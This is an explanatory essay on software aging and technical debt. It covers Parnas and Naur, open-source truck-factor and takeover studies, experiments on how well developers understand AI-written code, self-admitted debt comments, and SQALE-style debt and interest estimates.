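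Researchers often summarise such a grid by its propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could reach through any chain of dependencies. If each of the shop's three layers were one file, a change to storage could reach all three files, a change to the rules could reach two, and a change to the screens could reach only itself. That makes six out of a possible nine, or 67%. The home page's shortcut leaves the figure at 67%, because the screens already depended on storage through the rules. If a programmer instead made storage call a screen, the three files would form a loop and the figure would rise to 100%. Propagation cost is useful for detecting loops, but it can stay the same while programmers keep skipping layers.

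*How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (2013) reports on a later browser from the same project. Its propagation cost had held steady, and the average file had fewer direct dependencies than before. But 21% of the files were highly interconnected, a share that had risen significantly after version 3.0, and a change to a file picked at random could indirectly affect more than 2,300 others. That figure is an upper limit, since most changes don't alter anything that other files rely on. The redesign seems to have had lasting benefits, although part of the program became more tangled again. Neither Mozilla nor Firefox has a matching record of programmers' hours, so it is unclear how much easier the work became.

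### Parnas's remedies

Parnas's main advice was to design for change. Designers should estimate which kinds of change are likely before writing a program, and confine each kind to a small amount of code. The shop's designer did this by putting decisions about orders in one layer. Parnas complained that textbooks recommend the principle without teaching how to estimate how likely each change is, and that most programmers instead divide a program into processing steps.

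He also wanted programmers to record their design decisions as they made them. He once asked an undergraduate to document a broken program whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine so closely that he found changes that got it working again. Parnas also thought every design should be reviewed by someone responsible for the product's long-term future, who could veto changes that save time now but cause serious problems later. Such a reviewer might have caught the home page's shortcut.

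He did not test these remedies, and he did not expect them to prevent aging altogether, because designers cannot foresee every change. Eick and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that work done purely to keep code maintainable slows decay. Ahmad and colleagues counted 395 proposed ways of repairing a degraded architecture, but judged the research on repair much less mature than the research on detecting degradation.

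### Restructuring or starting again

Parnas described treatments of increasing severity for code that is already in poor condition. The mildest is to gather code that depends on the same decision into one module, which programmers can often do with little extra work while making some other change. A stronger one, which he called amputation, is to discard a section not worth saving and replace it with an artificial "stump" that does the job in some other way. When a company has let many versions of a product diverge, he recommended merging them into a single program with switches for the differences. A few companies he knew had cut their maintenance costs this way, though some of their customers found the hidden switches and turned on features they had not paid for.

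Rewriting the whole program is the most drastic option. It is most justified when the design rests on an assumption that has become false, as with the fixed telephones, because restoring the original design would bring back the false assumption. Rewriting can also be the only choice when nobody can change the program safely. Parnas had heard of old products with more than 2,000 known faults waiting to be fixed, and of some in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average.

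One argument against rewriting an old program is that the work takes longer if the old program keeps changing. As an invented example, suppose a rewrite needs 20 person-years of work. Five programmers could finish it in four years if the old program stayed the same. But if their colleagues keep adding features to it, and reproducing each year's additions takes another 2.5 person-years, the programmers gain only 2.5 person-years annually and need eight years. The owners could freeze the old program, but it would then age from lack of movement again.

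Old code also tends to have fewer faults. In a simpler, less accurate model from Eick and colleagues, a module's expected faults are proportional to its number of past edits, multiplied by 0.64 for each year of its code's average age. By that model, a module with 100 past edits and an average age of five years should have about as many faults as a new one with 11 edits. A programmer who rewrites a module from scratch will probably need more than 11 edits to get it right.

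That comparison is somewhat unfair to new code, because old lines may have survived by doing easy jobs, and nobody fitted the model to rewrites. Still, gradually restructuring a program and replacing individual parts that are beyond repair looks like the better default. It keeps code that years of use have tested, and it avoids having to match an old program that keeps changing. A full rewrite makes sense mainly when the program's basic assumptions are wrong. Parnas thought owners should set aside money and people for a replacement from the start.

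Programmers working on an old program need to know what it does and why, including exceptions that nobody wrote down. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this knowledge is mostly in the minds of the people who built the program, and they may have left.

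## What is lost when the original programmers leave

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers' main product is their understanding of how a program handles some activity in the real world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of something can do it well, and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it.

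### What a programmer with the theory can do

Naur described three abilities of the programmer that go beyond anything in a program's documents. The programmer can say which real-world activity each part of the code deals with. They can explain why each part is the way it is. And they can respond well to a demand for change, because they see how it resembles something the program already does.

The programmer who wrote the shop's Acme patch knows that one line of postage code implements a sales contract, and that free delivery stops at the border because the contract covers only domestic orders. If the shop later offers free delivery to schools, this programmer will probably recognise a second case of the same thing and may build the table of contracts. A newcomer who sees only an odd condition about Acme is more likely to add another one for schools.

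Naur thought that nobody could write the third ability down in full. A rule such as "put all customer contracts in the table" only helps a programmer who can tell whether a discount voucher counts as a contract. Another rule could cover vouchers, but someone would still have to judge when that rule applies. He compared seeing such similarities to recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine.

His argument also explains why programmers so easily commit what Parnas calls ignorant surgery. A programmer can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some fit the theory and others are patches, but only someone who has the theory can tell which is which.

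### Two groups and one compiler

Naur's main example is a compiler that programmers in group A wrote for a language he calls L. It worked very well. Group B then had to write a compiler for a slightly extended version of L on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract, group A gave group B personal advice and full documentation, including annotated code and written discussions of the design.

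Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that group A had discussed at length in the documentation. Instead, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's "power and simplicity". Group A saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

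Group B finished its compiler successfully. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over, without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

The review is good evidence that documents can fail people who want to use them. Group B was highly motivated and had the relevant information, but did not see that it applied. The ten years of decay are weaker evidence, because there was no second copy of the compiler, maintained by group A, to compare with. Late and unforeseen features might have damaged the structure even if group A had added them, though probably more slowly.

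Naur's other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documents that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily. The first group also had years more practice, but Naur would probably have answered that practice is how people acquire a theory of a program.

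### Program death and revival

Naur said a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years. Its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To keep a program alive, new programmers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's supervision.

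Reviving a program means that a new team rebuilds the theory behind it, which Naur called "strictly impossible" to do from documents alone. He thought the need would rarely arise, since the new programmers would almost always know something of the original team's thinking. Even then, he expected revival to be costly and to produce a theory that might not match the code. He thought the new team should usually discard the old code and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more.

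He gave no figures for that cost, and his advice seems most sensible for a program small enough to rewrite quickly.

The weaker form of the impossibility claim is that a new team can't recover exactly the theory the first team had. This is probably true, but it matters little if the new team can build another theory that works. The stronger form is that no team can learn enough from documents to change the program well. Parnas's undergraduate, who got an absent author's program working, is a small counterexample, but did not have to maintain the program afterwards.

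Better documentation might also help. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) recommends tests that capture what a program is for, and decision records, which are short notes of what a team decided, why, and what it chose not to do. In the shop, a test could check that Acme pays nothing for delivery within the home country. If a new programmer reorganised the postage code and dropped the special case, the test would fail, and the programmer would learn that somebody had wanted the exception. A decision record could explain that the exception comes from a contract and give the date the contract ends.

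Tests and records like these can supply much of Naur's second ability and some of the first. They help less with a demand that nobody foresaw, such as free delivery for schools, because the programmer still has to see how it resembles what the program already does. Group B had the design discussions in writing and still missed several such resemblances. The best evidence against Naur would be a set of programs that strangers took over and maintained well.

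### Truck factors and takeovers

Open-source projects come close to providing that, because their histories record who changed which file. Researchers estimate how much a project depends on a few people by computing its truck factor, the number of developers who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) to put the project at risk.

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) first scored each developer's authorship of each file, based on whether the developer created it and how many changes they made to it compared with other people. The highest scorers are the file's main authors. The truck factor is the size of the smallest group of developers who together are main authors of at least half the files. Suppose a project has ten files, and Ana is the main author of four, Ben of three, and three other people of one each. Ana alone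 falls short of half, but she and Ben together have seven, so the truck factor is 2.

A project loses its core team when all of its core developers leave. It counts as surviving if at least one new developer later writes enough of the code to become a core developer. Satis, for example, had two core developers, who made their last changes in August and December 2015. By January 2017 a third developer had done enough work to become one, so the project survived.

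Avelino and colleagues studied popular projects on GitHub, a website that hosts software. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on a much larger set that included many less popular projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost the whole core team at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Of those, attracted a new core developer | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |

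Popularity alone may not explain the gap between 16% and 90%, because the two groups describe different ways of counting departures. Avelino and colleagues treated a developer as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest change. That rule counts nobody as gone if all of a project's developers stop on the same day. Nourry and colleagues describe a looser rule, a year without any changes, which would count all of those developers as gone, and perhaps also a lone developer who took a year off and came back. Avelino and colleagues found that 18% of core developers had at some point gone more than a year between changes. The 90% therefore probably overestimates permanent departures, though most of the projects depended on a single person and were clearly fragile.

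*Myth: The loss of core developers is a critical issue for OSS communities*, by Nourry and colleagues, reports that nearly three-quarters of the open-source software (OSS) projects that lost their core team never attracted a new core developer. This result does not support calling the problem a myth. Some of those projects may have had no users left to be affected, but the study did not check.

The standard for "survival" in these studies is also low. A project survives if somebody new has written a large share of the code, whether or not they understood or kept the old design. Replacing half the files could be enough. Naur's compiler could have counted as a survivor throughout the ten years in which its structure became useless.

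The takeovers are still evidence against the strictest reading of Naur. In 41% of Avelino and colleagues' surviving projects, all the new core developers were newcomers, who made their first change only after the old core team had gone. Avelino and colleagues emailed 144 of the developers who had taken projects over and received 33 answers. The help they mentioned most often was friendly and active owners or members, so they often had someone to ask and did not have to work from documents alone. About half had taken on the work because they already used the software. But a few said they had trouble getting permission to change the code because the maintainers were absent or had abandoned the project, so they presumably had little contact with the original team. Naur's "strictly impossible" therefore looks too strong, although nobody checked how well the new developers' changes fitted the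 old designs.

The truck factor is based on the assumption that the people who wrote a file understand it. Naur would have accepted that for code that programmers worked out themselves, but the assumption is much less safe when a language model wrote the code credited to a developer.

### Cognitive debt

In a February 2026 blog post, Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, argued that AI coding tools make lost understanding a bigger threat than technical debt. She called this loss cognitive debt because it is in developers' minds rather than in the code. Even if a model produces readable code, developers may not know what the program is supposed to do, how it carries out their intentions or how to change it. She traced the idea to Naur.

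Her example was a student team on an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when Storey met them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. She concluded that they had built up cognitive debt faster than technical debt. The code may also have been messy, as she acknowledged, so it is unclear how much each kind of debt contributed. She does not say in the post how much of the code AI had written.

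Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described something similar in his own work. He had models add whole features and did not review the code. This worked surprisingly well, but he found himself "getting lost in my own projects" and eventually could not decide confidently what to do next.

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 such accounts, mostly from practitioners, and reported that the debt can build up unnoticed behind working code and passing tests. Many of the accounts were responses to Storey's post, so they are not independent evidence of how common the problem is. The review usefully defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. By this definition, not understanding the shop's postage code creates no debt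 if nobody ever needs to change it.

### What happens to understanding when AI writes the code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the most direct experiment. Its 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and read the description of a third task without solving it. They were then asked to find errors planted in their own two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task. They had not known this test was coming.

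| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time searching for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

The assistant saved participants about ten minutes of writing, but added half a minute of searching and led to roughly one more missed error for every three participants. For a single short task, the time saved outweighs those losses. Participants also understood the AI's code much better than code they had never seen, so asking for code and checking it does build some understanding. One participant, explaining how little checking they had done, called it "a problem for my future self". But participants were tested in the same session, and part of the gap between their own code and the AI's came from memory. They said they had remembered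 the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own work, and for 34% in the AI's. The experiment can't show whether the gap would grow or shrink over several months.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a larger task, building a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their files directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. There was no reliable gap on questions about what would happen if somebody changed a particular piece.

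All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better than the others, despite starting from more accurate websites. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this advantage, the students who had used the agent did worse. This result is the most relevant to maintenance because it suggests that poor understanding can offset the benefit of good code at the next change.

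Programmers more often work on existing code than start from nothing. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students worked faster and passed more tests with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than without it, and there was no detectable difference in how well they understood the application. But all of them worked without Copilot first, so practice with the application could have hidden a loss of understanding, and 15 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

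How developers use AI tools may matter as much as whether they use them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn a new programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster. But the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, against 39% for the four who had it write everything. These groups are very small and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions might have scored well anyway.

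Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people understand code less well when AI writes it for them, at least soon afterwards. But the experiments tested individuals on small programs for an hour or two. Storey is concerned with what a whole team loses over months, which no controlled study has yet measured.

### Whether forgetting is a problem

Storey accepts that programmers have always relied on code they do not understand. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, goes further and calls abstraction "a license to forget". Hardly any programmer today reads the machine instructions a compiler produces, and someone writing a phone app could not also keep the operating system and processor in mind. Forgetting the lower layers lets programmers think about the higher ones. Haldar also objects to the word "debt", because people borrow deliberately and often sensibly,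 as a start-up does when it needs to find customers before its money runs out.

The comparison with compilers is only partly convincing. Programmers don't need to understand a compiler's output because they never edit it; they change the source code and run the compiler again. Most teams keep AI-written code and go on changing it, so they need somebody or something that understands it. Haldar concedes that in most cases people can't yet throw the code away and regenerate it from a description, although he thinks this already works for some kinds of application. He also warns that people are bad at supervising a system that is nearly good enough, because it takes away the everyday work that would have taught them to catch its mistakes.

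Willison thinks a guess and a quick glance are enough for code that just fetches some data and prints it in a standard format, but that not understanding the core of an application makes new features harder to plan.

Some of what Naur meant by a theory is knowledge of the business rather than of a lower layer of the software. A programmer can safely forget how the postage code stores its fees, but when the contract ends, someone will need to know why Acme pays nothing, however good the tools become. Storey calls missing records of this kind "intent debt". She thinks people should write down their reasons when they make a decision, because the reasons can be impossible to recover later. Programmers already do this in one common situation, when they knowingly take a shortcut and leave a comment in the code to admit it.

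## Shortcuts that programmers admit in comments

Self-admitted technical debt is a shortcut that its author acknowledges in writing, usually in a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores). For example, the programmer might have written "TODO: replace with a table of contracts" above the Acme patch. Potdar and Shihab introduced the term in 2014.

*A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) quotes a comment from ArgoUML, a program for drawing software designs: "TODO: - This method is too complex, lets break it up". It also quotes "Hack to allow entire URL to be provided in host field" from the testing tool JMeter. The first comment describes a repair the programmer wants made, while the second only explains why the code looks odd.

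Comments like these are useful to researchers because a project's history shows when programmers added and removed each one, which is true of few other kinds of technical debt.

### Finding the comments

Potdar and Shihab read 101,762 comments from four large open-source programs and listed 62 phrases that signal an admitted shortcut, including "fixme", "probably a bug" and "hope everything will work". Anyone can search for these phrases, but a list based on four projects may miss phrases that programmers use elsewhere. Later researchers therefore sorted comments by hand and used them to train classifiers to recognise admitted shortcuts. One team sorted 62,566 comments from ten projects.

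A classifier can make two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really admit debt, and recall is the share of real admissions that the classifier flags. Researchers usually combine the two into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*FIXME* (Muse, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) reports F1 scores of 0.4 to 0.6 for an early classifier and 0.74 for a later method. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, used a tool based on the later method, and cite a score of 0.82 from earlier tests. They read 377 comments that the tool had flagged in projects built around language models, and judged 166 (44%) to be false detections. Precision was therefore 56%, so the F1 score on this software can't have been above 0.72, even if the tool missed nothing. Another 68 comments were too vague to classify, and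 some consisted only of the word "TODO".

The tool flagged 3.95% of comments in language-model projects, 4.10% in other machine-learning projects and 3.23% in ordinary software. If 44% of the flagged comments in language-model projects are false positives, the true figure there is about 2.2%. Selvanayagam and colleagues did not check samples from the other two groups, so the tool's errors could account for the differences between the three.

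### Measuring how long a comment lasts

Some comments are still in the code when a study ends, and nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call them censored.

Suppose a study follows five comments that programmers wrote on different dates. They removed three of the comments, after 100, 200 and 600 days. The other two, aged 300 and 900 days, are still there when the study ends. The median of the three known lifetimes is 200 days, but it leaves out the 900-day comment, which has already lasted longer than any of the removed ones.

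The usual remedy is Kaplan–Meier estimation. At each age when a comment was removed, researchers calculate what share of the comments they were still following survived. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the chance that a comment lasts beyond it.

| Age in days | Comments still followed | Removed | Estimated share that lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
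| 600 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The 300-day comment counts among those followed at 100 and 200 days, then drops out of the calculation. The estimated share of comments still in place first falls to half or less at 600 days, so the median lifetime is 600 days, three times the figure from removed comments alone. The method assumes that censored comments are as likely to be removed later as others that reached the same age. This could be wrong if, for example, a project has recently become stricter about clearing them up.

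### What the studies found

Potdar and Shihab found admitted debt in 2.4% to 31% of files, depending on the project. According to Muse and colleagues, experienced developers introduced most of it, and the amount did not correlate with time pressure or code complexity. Experienced developers may be more willing to admit a shortcut, or better at recognising one. Programmers eventually removed 26.3% to 63.5% of the comments, although *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (Melin, Eisty and colleagues, 2026) quotes a higher range from the same study.

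In 2016 Bavota and Russo extended the work to 159 projects. Programmers removed about 57% of the comments admitting shortcuts, but the total kept rising because they added new ones faster. Even the removed comments had lasted more than 1,000 commits on average.

The most quoted figures for how long these comments last come from Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, a 2017 study of five open-source projects. Across the projects, the median lifetime ranged from about 18 to 172 days and the average from 82 to 613 days. Muse and colleagues swap the two, reporting the medians as averages and the averages as medians. Maldonado and colleagues also found that the person who wrote a comment was usually the one who removed it.

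Two 2026 studies report much longer lifetimes. Melin and colleagues examined nine scientific programs, and Selvanayagam and colleagues compared 477 projects of three kinds, 159 of each.

| Study | Software | Comments removed | Median lifetime in days | Comments the median covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maldonado and colleagues | Five open-source projects | 40.5–90.6% | 18–172 | Apparently removed ones only |
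| Melin and colleagues | Nine scientific programs | 15.0–58.6% | 112–497 | Removed ones only |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | Language-model projects | 49.1% | 553 | All |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | Other machine-learning projects | 53.9% | 401 | All |
| Selvanayagam and colleagues | Ordinary software | 55.8% | 776 | All |

Part of the apparent increase comes from a difference in method, since only the last three rows account for comments that were still present. Those rows also show that the share removed is a poor measure of how long comments last. Ordinary software has both the highest share removed and the longest median lifetime, probably because its projects are older and their programmers have had more time to remove comments.

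Melin and colleagues report that removed comments had lasted a median of about 279 days, but this figure is the average of nine project medians. Two-thirds of the removed comments came from one program, Trilinos, where the median was 166 days, so the median for all removed comments is probably well below 279. The low removal rate is better evidence than this median that scientific software keeps its shortcuts. On average, programmers had removed only 37.8% of the comments, so the median lifetime of all comments, including those still in place, is almost certainly much longer than 279 days. Projects with less code per contributor tended to remove a larger share. Spack, with about 280 lines per contributor, removed 58.6%, and VisIt, with about 67,000, removed 15%.

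Selvanayagam and colleagues examined the first admitted shortcut in each file. In language-model projects, programmers removed only 4.2% of these, compared with 49.1% of all admitted shortcuts. The researchers conclude that early shortcuts become part of a file's design and take too much work to revisit.

This is plausible, but their counts do not fit together. In ordinary software they found 14,805 admitted shortcuts and a removal rate of 55.8%, which means about 8,260 removals. Of those shortcuts, 10,359 were the first in their file, and programmers removed 432 of these (4.2%). Even if they had removed all the other 4,446, the total would be only 4,878. The two removal rates must measure different things, perhaps because they treat deleted files differently, so the gap between 4.2% and 49.1% may be largely an artefact. The dates do not fit either. The median file in a language-model project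 reportedly went 1,144 days before its first admitted shortcut, but the study was meant to cover projects begun since November 2022, and its data collection ended about 1,100 days later.

### Whether a removed comment means a repaired shortcut

All these figures are based on comments, and a programmer can remove a comment without repairing anything. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to the five projects that Maldonado and colleagues had studied. They first set aside comments that programmers had only reworded or moved. (Such changes are a common difficulty, and AlOmar, Christians and colleagues (2021), in *SATDBailiff*, built a tool to track comments through them.) For the remaining 1,691 comments, they looked at what happened to the method, or function, that each comment described. Java, the language of these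 projects, groups methods into classes.

| What the programmer did when the comment disappeared | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| Deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| Left the method unchanged | 176 | 10% |
| Changed the method | 779 | 46% |

Deleting the code ends the debt in the sense that the shortcut causes no more extra work, but it is not evidence that programmers go back and repair their shortcuts.

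The 176 comments whose methods stayed the same are harder to interpret. In Gerrit, a program for reviewing code, a developer removed a comment about the need for a more meaningful sorting order after deciding the existing order was reasonable. In the Tomcat web server, a developer removed a comment about work that an earlier change had apparently finished. In other cases the shortcut may still be there, without a comment to warn the next programmer.

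A change to the method doesn't guarantee a repair either, because the programmer may have been changing something else. In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) read a random sample of 335 removals from the same five projects. In 49 of them, the comment had not really been removed or had never admitted debt (for example, "It is always a good idea to call this method when exiting an application"). Only 120 of the 286 genuine removals (42%) fixed the problem that the comment described.

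Together, these results give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts programmers repaired. After Zampetti and colleagues removed duplicates, the five projects had 3,727 comments flagged as debt, of which 2,243, or 60%, had disappeared. If 120 in every 335 disappearances were repairs, programmers repaired about 22% of the flagged shortcuts. That share could still rise as they repair older ones, but it is far below the 60% that a count of comments would suggest.

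Some comments mark shortcuts that the programmer plans to fix once something outside their control happens. Maipradit and colleagues call these "on-hold" debt, and give the example "TODO remove these methods if/when they are available in the base class!!!" Selvanayagam and colleagues found similar comments in language-model projects, such as "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is an outside library. The programmer may never notice that the condition has been met. Maipradit and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise on-hold comments and extract their conditions, as a first step towards a tool that would tell programmers when a shortcut can be repaired.

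### Comments that blame AI

Programmers have also begun to leave comments about code that a language model wrote. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript code on GitHub for comments that mentioned AI tools. They found 6,540 distinct comments from November 2022 to July 2025, of which 96 contained "TODO", "FIXME", "HACK" or "XXX". They read these 96 and kept the 81 that involved real use of AI and admitted technical debt.

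Only 22 of the 81 comments blamed the AI for a fault, as in "TODO: Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT". The largest group, 34 comments, expressed doubt about code that nobody had checked but that might be fine. Another 19 described AI as a way to reduce debt, for example by writing missing tests, and the AI's role was unclear in the remaining six.

One comment reads "TODO: Copilot suggested this function (I have no clue what the regex is doing)". (A regex is a compact pattern for searching text.) This is cognitive debt in Storey's sense, except that the programmer has written it down. Al Mujahid and Imran also found that 21% of the comments concerned missing or inadequate tests, against 2% in earlier work on ordinary comments. That gap is only suggestive, because they had 81 comments and the two sets were selected differently. The study can't show how often AI-written code contains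 shortcuts, because programmers who paste in code without doubting it have no reason to leave a comment.

### Debt that comments do not record

The same limitation applies to ordinary code. The programmer who made the shop's home page call storage directly did not know the rule, so could not have admitted breaking it. The second programmer, who added a check to the home page with a release due, knew the rule and could have left a comment. Comment counts are therefore better evidence of shortcuts that people take knowingly than of ignorant surgery. The counts also depend on habit, because a team that writes "TODO" freely will seem to have more debt than one that never does.

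Tools that scan code for known bad patterns can find some of the problems that programmers do not admit. Zabardast (2020), in *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items*, tracked problems of this kind and found that programmers tended to remove bugs faster than the others. What the tools flag overlaps only partly with what programmers admit in comments. Melin and colleagues cite a study in which SonarQube, one such tool, had flagged a problem near 36% of the comments admitting debt.

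Most of the evidence also comes from open-source projects. It may still largely apply to industrial software, because a survey of 52 industrial developers and 49 open-source contributors found that the two groups annotate their shortcuts in very similar ways (summarised in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, 2023).

Comments are least informative about how much harm a shortcut does. Melin and colleagues scored each comment by how closely its wording resembled a list of terms that suggest urgency, and compared the scores with SonarQube's severity ratings for problems within two lines of the comment. The correlation was only 0.16. A shortcut that slows down every later change may be marked with only a "TODO" while a harmless one has an urgent comment.

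## Measuring technical debt and its interest

Comments show where programmers think the shortcuts are, but not how much work each one creates. A manager deciding whether to spend two weeks on a repair needs to compare the principal with the interest, ideally with both in hours of work. Scanning tools can estimate the principal within minutes. Interest is harder to estimate because it depends on future changes to the code.

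### Adding up the repairs

SonarQube and several similar tools calculate principal with SQALE, a free method from France. According to Kuznetcov's *Measuring Architectural Technical Debt*, SQALE adds up the effort needed to make the code meet a set of quality requirements. Each rule in a tool has an assumed repair time, which the tool multiplies by the number of violations. It then adds up the results for all the rules. In an example from Security Reviewer's *SQALE and Technical Debt*, four violations of a rule against unstructured code, at four minutes each, add 16 minutes to the principal.

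Large programs have more violations than small ones, so the tools also divide the principal by the estimated effort of rewriting the program from scratch. According to *Longitudinal Evaluation of Open-Source Software Maintainability* (2020), SonarQube by default gives its best rating, A, to code with a ratio below 5%, and its worst, E, to code above 50%. CppDepend's *Smart Technical Debt Estimation* estimates this effort from the number of lines and a setting for how many days programmers need to write 1,000 of them.

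Suppose the online shop's software has 50,000 lines, and a tool finds 1,500 violations that take 20 minutes each on average to fix. The principal is 500 hours, or 62.5 working days. If the setting is 20 days per 1,000 lines, rebuilding takes 1,000 days and the ratio is 6.25%, above the 5% limit for an A. If somebody changes the setting to 30 days, the ratio falls to 4.2% and the shop gets an A with no change to the code. Adding 20,000 lines that have no violations but that the shop doesn't need would also bring the ratio below 5%.

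The repair times are estimates too. CISQ's *Estimating the Cost of Corrective Maintenance* describes a standard that takes its default times from a survey of developers and adjusts them for factors such as the component's complexity. The principal also depends on how many violations are counted. According to Kuznetcov, a report by CAST, which sells its own scanning tool, assumed that owners would fix only half of the severe violations, a quarter of the medium ones and a tenth of the minor ones. For a hypothetical program with 100 severe, 400 medium and 1,000 minor violations, each taking an hour to fix, that gives a principal of 250 hours, compared with 1,500 if every violation is counted.

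These problems matter less if a team uses one tool with the same settings for years and only watches the trend. But whatever its settings, a tool misses debt that breaks none of its rules. The Acme patch raised the postage function's complexity to 5, half of McCabe's limit, so a tool that enforces the limit would add nothing to the principal. It would also miss the home page's direct call to storage unless somebody had configured it to check the three layers. A workshop report from Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, describes much of the debt in old systems as hidden, undocumented design problems that nobody can find by analysing the source code.

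### Estimating interest from a quality rating

SQALE gives no estimate of the interest. One way to get one is to compare the yearly effort of maintaining a program with the effort it would need if its code were better, an approach that Nugroho, Visser and Kuipers (2011), in *An empirical model of technical debt and interest*, turned into a formula. *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a review of 66 studies, sets out the model as follows:

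ME = (MF × RV) / QF

RV = SS × TF

QF = 2^((quality level − 3) / 2)

ME is the maintenance effort per year. MF, the maintenance fraction, is the percentage of the program that people change in a year. RV, the rebuild value, is the effort of building the program again. It equals the system's size (SS) multiplied by a technology factor (TF), which converts lines of a given programming language into effort. QF is a quality factor based on a rating from one to five stars.

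SIG, a software consultancy in Amsterdam, rates programs on properties such as duplication and the size of each unit of code by comparing them with other programs. According to O'Reilly's *How SIG Measures Maintainability*, a program gets five stars for a property if it is in the top 5% of a benchmark of several hundred systems, and four if it is in the next 30%.

If the shop's software would take 1,000 days to rebuild and programmers change 15% of it each year, the formula gives these figures:

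| Stars | Quality factor | Maintenance per year | Interest per year, compared with five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 300 days | 225 days |
| 2 | 0.71 | 212 days | 137 days |
| 3 | 1 | 150 days | 75 days |
| 4 | 1.41 | 106 days | 31 days |
| 5 | 2 | 75 days | 0 |

Few teams aim for five stars, so it is often more useful to measure the gap between two realistic levels. Improving the shop from two stars to four would save 106 days a year. If the work took 200 days, the team would recover that time in just under two years.

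The quality factor is the weak point. It assumes that two extra stars exactly halve a program's maintenance cost, whatever the program does and whoever works on it. The review calls this a simplified model. Because one factor covers the whole program, the shop can't use it to decide which files to repair first.

### When a repair pays for itself

For a single flaw, as with the Acme patch, dividing the principal by the saving per change gives the number of changes needed to break even. A repair that takes ten days and saves half a day each time somebody changes the file breaks even after 20 changes. That is about five months in a file that programmers change every week and 20 years in one they change once a year, yet a scanning tool would assign the flaw the same principal in both. Borg, Pruvost and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing, not Diminishing*, accordingly see little value in repairing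 files that nobody works on.

The 2021 review states the rule as a ratio, the principal divided by all the interest the team would otherwise incur. The repair is worth doing if the ratio is below 1. If the team expects 40 more changes before it retires the file, the interest is 20 days and the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. Because the changes may never happen, templates for recording debt often include the probability of the interest as well as its amount. If there is only a 40% chance that the shop will keep the feature, the expected interest is eight days, the ratio is 1.25, and the team should leave the file alone.

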